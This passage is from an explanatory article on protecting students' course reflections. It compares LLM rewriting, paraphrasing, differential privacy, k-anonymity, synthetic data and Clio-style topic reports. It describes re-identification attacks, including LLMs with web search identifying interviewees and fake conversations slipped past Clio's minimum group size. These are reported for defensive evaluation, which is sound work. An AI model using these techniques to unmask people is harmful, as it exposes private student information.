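Li and colleagues don't claim a formal privacy guarantee. SEAMS also doesn't remove PII, so the team would have to do that separately. To create the templates, Li and colleagues sent each original post to a commercial OpenAI model, with their ethics board's permission. A team that wants to keep the text away from outside companies would need a local model, and the one they tried matched expert templates less closely. The whole process took about 22 seconds per post on five professional graphics cards. At that rate, the course's 4,800 reflections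 would take about 29 hours.

#### A plain paraphrase hides more

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduces DP-Prompt, a much simpler method in which a language model paraphrases the text with its temperature setting raised so that it chooses words more randomly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DP-Prompt hid authors better than SEAMS on both datasets. It also made posts more formal, adding capital letters and tidying the grammar.

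Which is better depends on whether anyone needs the writer's style. A developer training a forum assistant wants posts that sound like students. In a test with 24 current students, SEAMS beat DP-Prompt in about two-thirds of judgements on which rewrite sounded more like the original writer. That helps the developer, but it may also make it easier for classmates to recognise the writer. The course's lecturer only wants to know what people found difficult in the reading, so for that purpose the team should choose the plain paraphrase. Better still, it could stop after the first step of SEAMS and use only the bullet points about the reading.

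A determined attacker can undo much of the protection that paraphrasing gives by training on paraphrased text. Utpala and colleagues trained a program to identify which of ten people had written each of a set of film reviews, and it reached an F1 score of 0.99 on the original reviews. Paraphrasing the reviews with an early ChatGPT model cut this score by 54% when the program was trained only on originals, but by just 10% when it was trained on paraphrased reviews. A classmate could create similar training data by paraphrasing course forum posts that show their writers' names.

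### Details that survive a rewrite

A faithful rewrite keeps the content, and content can identify people too. In one of Utpala and colleagues' sample reviews, a complaint about a $3.25 club soda keeps the price after paraphrasing. Li and colleagues tried an attack that compared meaning instead of style among students who write alike. SEAMS reduced the attack's ratio only from 6.5 to 5.9 for the university posts and from 9.5 to 9.2 for Stanford's. A faithful rewrite would also keep the detail about Hanna's rowing.

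Wen and Li measured what it takes to hide content from a language model that can search the web. They used the 143 already identifiable interviews from their masking test.

| Change to the interviews | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Names masked | 62% |
| Names masked, then paraphrased | 46% |
| Revealing phrases deleted | 35% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34% |

Wen and Li trained a small open model to find the revealing phrases, using records of earlier attacks that included what the attackers had searched for. Deleting those phrases changed only 2.6% of the characters. The course team can get the same information more simply from its recognition test, where the tutors can note which passage identified each writer. Replacing "rowing starts at five" with "an early commitment" keeps the reason Hanna fell behind but removes the clue to her identity.

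Replacing real details with false ones protected privacy about as well as deleting them, but it is a poor choice for research or teaching. If software changes Hanna's brother to a grandmother, anyone studying young carers gets wrong data. Some of the models also flagged the false details as inconsistent with the rest of the interview, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

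### Differential privacy for counts

Totals avoid most of these problems because they contain no text, but they can still reveal something about one person. Suppose the university's wellbeing committee asks for a weekly count of reflections that mention distress, a new use of the data that would require students' consent. The committee can't open the reflections, and the team never reports a count below ten. In week 6 the count is 12. Hanna then withdraws her consent, and the team runs the count again without her and gets 11. A student on the committee who knows that Hanna withdrew can now tell that her reflection mentioned distress.

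Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released. Liu, Shakya and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T]

Here D and D′ are two sets of reflections that are identical except that only one includes Hanna's. M is the procedure that produces the released number, and T is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold whichever set comes first. The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

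If someone knows what every other student wrote and thinks there is a 50% chance that Hanna mentioned distress, seeing a count released with ε = 1 can make them at most 73% sure that she did. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

The usual way to meet the definition for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its spread depends on ε and on the sensitivity, the most that one person can change the true answer. Each student writes one reflection a week, so the sensitivity is 1:

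scale = sensitivity / ε

standard deviation = √2 × scale

Each extra step away from zero makes an amount of noise e^ε times less likely. Any number the committee sees is therefore at most e^ε times as likely with a true count of 12 as with 11, as the definition requires.

| ε | Standard deviation | 95% of results are within | Likely result if the true count is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 9 to 15 |
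| 0.1 | 14 | 30 | 0 to 42 |

The committee could work with the first row. An error of 30 makes the second row useless for a count this small, but it would hardly matter in a count of 5,000.

The sensitivity is 1 only if the model labels each reflection separately. If it reads all 400 in one prompt and reports a total, one unusual reflection might change how it labels the others, so the calculation no longer holds.

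#### Adding up twelve weeks

Each release weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Twelve weekly counts with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 12, and e¹² is about 163,000, a limit so loose that it guarantees almost no protection. The worst case is a student who mentions distress every week, probably the one the team most wants to protect, because the noise is different each time and tends to cancel out over the term.

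| What the team releases | Total ε | Standard deviation of each number |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve weekly counts, each with ε = 1 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Twelve weekly counts, each with ε = 1/12 | 1 | 17 |
| One count of students who mentioned distress at least once in the term | 1 | 1.4 |

The third option is accurate and private, but its results arrive too late to help anyone during the course. Rerunning a count after a withdrawal is another release, so the team has to reserve some of the privacy budget for it too.

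Liu, Shakya and colleagues advise against differential privacy for small datasets and for analyses that need exact answers. The noise doesn't shrink with the group, so an error of three that barely matters among 400 students could badly distort a count for a seminar of 20. They report that people in machine learning generally regard an ε of up to 1 as strong protection and one between 1 and 10 as a reasonable compromise.

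Adding noise also doesn't protect learners' privacy from the lecturer, who can read the originals. It makes sense for counts that go to a committee, another university or the public.

Companies sometimes oversell differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a vendor guaranteeing that its software makes re-identification impossible. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess such claims. A university should at least ask what the value of ε is, whether the guarantee protects one reflection or everything a student wrote, and how many releases it covers.

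#### Why whole texts are harder

A student can change a count by only one but can write anything in a reflection. If Hanna's reflection is rewritten with differential privacy and a small ε, any given output must be almost as likely whatever she wrote, so a reader can learn almost nothing about her week from it.

DP-Prompt's formula shows the problem in numbers. Utpala and colleagues prove that a paraphrase has an ε of at most:

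ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T

Here *n* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the paraphrase, b₁ and b₂ are the lowest and highest scores the model may give a token when choosing the next one, and T is the temperature. A typical reflection in the course has about 540 tokens. With a score range of 10 and a temperature of 1.5, ε comes to 7,200. To bring ε down to 1, the team would have to narrow the range to about 0.001, which would make every token in the model's vocabulary almost equally likely and produce gibberish. Li and colleagues followed the published experiments and set no limits on the scores, so their DP-Prompt results have no known ε. The method hid authors fairly well in practice because it paraphrases, and the "DP" in its name is no reason to assume a privacy guarantee.

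Older methods add noise to each word separately and damage the text more. One turned a reviewer's "seared tuna appetizer" into a "seared tuna dessert".

#### Training a model with differential privacy

If a university wants to train a model on reflections, it can add noise during training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a batch of texts. The differentially private version works out the adjustment for each text separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, adds them together and then adds noise. No single text can change the model much, so it is much harder for an attacker to extract a passage or work out whether the model trained on it. The same protection applies to everything the model writes later.

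Capping the influence of each reflection protects each one separately, but Hanna wrote twelve. To protect her, the program has to cap the combined influence of all her texts, which requires more noise for the same ε. Even then, the people who run the training can still read everything. The loss of quality is often largest for unusual records and under-represented groups, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz note in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). In the course, those might be second-language writers or the few students with caring duties.

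There is little evidence from education on how much differential privacy helps. Liu, Shakya and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which Open University students would pass, adding noise at three different stages with values of ε from 0.01 to 10,000. They then ran a membership inference attack and subtracted its false alarm rate from its success rate. The difference stayed at about 0.02 or below, where 1 would be a perfect attack. But it was that low even with ε at 10,000, when there is practically no noise, so the attack was too weak to show what the noise achieved. The model was also trained on a table of student records, and a language model trained on reflections has far more to memorise.

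### k-anonymity, for tables

A table of student records needs a different kind of protection, because someone can match its rows to rows in another list. A table is *k*-anonymous if every row looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. The software does this by generalising values, such as changing an age of 19 to "18–21", or by suppressing part of a value, such as the last digits of a postcode. This invented table has *k* = 2.

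| Age | Home town | Sport | Released age | Released area | Released sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Millbrook | Rowing | 18–21 | North | Water sports |
| 20 | Oakfield | Swimming | 18–21 | North | Water sports |
| 23 | Easton | Football | 22–25 | South | Ball sports |
| 25 | Harwick | Tennis | 22–25 | South | Ball sports |

Someone who knows that Hanna is a 19-year-old rower from Millbrook can't tell which of the table's first two rows is hers. But if the table also shows that both students went to counselling, that person still learns that Hanna did.

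The Open University used *k* = 5 for the public dataset that Liu, Shakya and colleagues later worked with. How much accuracy predictions lose depends on which columns lose detail. In *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining*, Stinar, Xiong and Bosch steered the software towards blurring the columns that mattered least for predictions. Across five student datasets, this made predictions about 31% more accurate, on average, than ordinary k-anonymisation did. The team should therefore decide what it wants to analyse before it anonymises the table.

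K-anonymity doesn't suit text because practically every reflection is unique. To make five reflections identical, the software would have to generalise them until all five read something like "a student had difficulties for personal reasons". Click logs are also hard to handle. Ito and colleagues point out that ARX, probably the most widely used tool for checking re-identification risk in educational data, accepts tables but not lists of events. The team could still use k-anonymity for a table of ages, programmes and final marks that it wants to publish alongside the noisy counts.

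### Synthetic student data

Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. The two main ways to produce synthetic reflections have very different privacy risks.

A team can ask a general model to write a reflection as a first-year student who is struggling with statistics. The prompt contains no real student's text, so almost no course data can leak, but the results tend to sound alike. Li and colleagues cite research showing that general models fail to capture the range of personalities, abilities and writing habits in a real class. Such reflections are fine for testing whether the export works or for training staff to use a dashboard, but they are not evidence of what students find hard.

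The alternative is to train a model on the real reflections and have it write new ones. These should be more realistic, but the model may repeat passages it has memorised. Artificial text built from the facts of one person's life can also identify that person, as the AgentDoxx interviews did. The team should test for leaks before it shares anything:

- Search the synthetic reflections for long runs of words that also appear in the real ones.
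- Plant a few invented reflections in the training data, with sentences nobody else would write, such as "my tortoise ate the week 4 handout". If the tortoise turns up in the output, real students' sentences can too.
- Keep 2,400 of the 4,800 reflections out of training, chosen by student so that nobody's writing is in both halves. For each synthetic reflection, find the most similar real one. If the model hasn't copied, the closest match should come from the training half about 50% of the time. A figure of 70% would be a clear warning.

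Passing these tests shows only that these attacks failed. As Liu, Shakya and colleagues explain, simulated attacks put a lower limit on how much a system leaks and ε puts an upper limit on it, so the strongest case combines the two. Training the generator with differential privacy provides the upper limit, but it makes the text blander, and rare experiences may disappear.

Even with good synthetic reflections, analysts can't answer some questions. They can't link the reflections to later marks, because no real student wrote them, and a generator trained on last year's course has no information about this week's reading.

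### Reporting only topics

For the weekly summary, the most promising approach is to let software read the text and show people only the topics. AI companies use this approach to study their own users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic finds patterns in millions of conversations without anyone reading them. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. A program then groups similar summaries and discards small groups. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a third checks the descriptions for private information.

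In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions design their own studies with this system, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic staff reviewed the description of each group of conversations by hand before sharing it. A course team can easily do the same review, since a weekly report might contain only 15 topics.

The minimum group size is harder to copy. Annamalai and colleagues give a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would drop, while OpenAI publishes only results that combine 100 users. In a course of 400, a minimum of 50 would hide any difficulty that affected fewer than one student in eight. The impact assessment's minimum of ten is more useful but less safe. The minimum should apply to students rather than conversations. Otherwise, one student who asked the AI tutor about the same problem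 ten times could meet it alone.

#### When minimum sizes fail

Minimum group sizes rely on the other members of a group being genuine. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and showed that an outsider who adds fake conversations can get around the minimum and expose what one real user wrote. A model asked to check the results approved all 163 descriptions from which they had extracted someone's illness.

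The attack worked less often in larger collections. When Claude models ran the system, the attack exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic told the researchers that it was exploring better filters, and that the outside testers in its own audit couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who add conversations. A course's collection is at the small end of this range. But only enrolled students can submit reflections, one each per week, so an attacker could more easily add many messages to the forum and tutor chats.

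Differential privacy offers a firmer defence. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system similar to Clio that adds noise to the grouping of conversations and to the size of each group. It takes at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, adds noise to the keyword counts, and gives only the top keywords to the model that writes each group's description. That model never sees a conversation, so it can't repeat one. It might still invent details to fill the gaps. The prompt for a similar system in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) forbids inventing examples, names or quotations.

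When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at ε = 25, which is very weak protection, 15–51% of the illnesses they extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. An attacker therefore couldn't rely on any single answer extracted from Urania.

The loss of detail is severe. Liu, Cohen and colleagues measured how many topics from a non-private report also appeared in their private one. The share was 72% when the privacy budgets added up to an ε of about 17, and 8% when they added up to about 5. Noise can also push an empty group over the minimum size, in which case the system picks keywords at random and reports a topic that nobody raised. The stated ε applies to a single conversation, so a student with six tutor chats gets much weaker protection.

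#### A fixed list of topics

The course can avoid most of this loss because the lecturer knows what the reading covers. The team can write a list of 20 concepts in advance, plus "other", and have a local model assign each reflection to no more than three of them. One student can change the counts by at most three in total, so the sensitivity is 3. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.2, and 95% of counts are within 9 of the true value. If 64 students struggled with sampling error, the report would probably show between 55 and 73, which is accurate enough to plan a lecture. Difficulties that nobody predicted would all be counted as "other".

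Twelve such reports have a total ε of 12, as before. The team can accept that more readily here, because revealing that Hanna didn't understand sampling error would be much less harmful than revealing that she was in distress. If only the lecturer sees the report, the team can leave out the noise and keep the minimum of ten.

### Choosing a technique

| Technique | Attacker it stops or slows down | Who can still get through | Analysis it spoils |
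|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS rewriting | Someone comparing writing styles | Anyone who recognises the events described | Exact wording and individual style |
| Plain paraphrase, such as DP-Prompt | The same, more effectively | Someone who practises on paraphrased posts, or recognises the events | Tone, grammar and how students write |
| Deleting or blurring revealing details | A stranger with web search, and some classmates | A friend who needs only one remaining clue | The particular reasons why students fell behind |
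| k-anonymity | Someone matching a table of students against another list | Someone who learns a trait that the whole group shares | Rare combinations of traits |
| Counts with Laplace noise | Someone comparing releases, even with full knowledge of every other student | Anyone who can open the originals | Small groups and small weekly changes |
| Training with differential privacy | Someone trying to extract the training text from a model | Anyone with access to the training text | Rare topics and under-represented groups |
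| Synthetic reflections from a privately trained generator | Someone looking for a real student in a shared file | Anyone with access to the training text | Individual progress and this week's difficulties |
| Topic reports with a minimum group size | A casual reader of the report | Someone who adds fake conversations or compares two reports | Problems that affect only a few students |
| Topic reports with differential privacy | The same reader, and attackers who add fake conversations | Anyone who can open the originals | Most topics, unless the list is fixed in advance |
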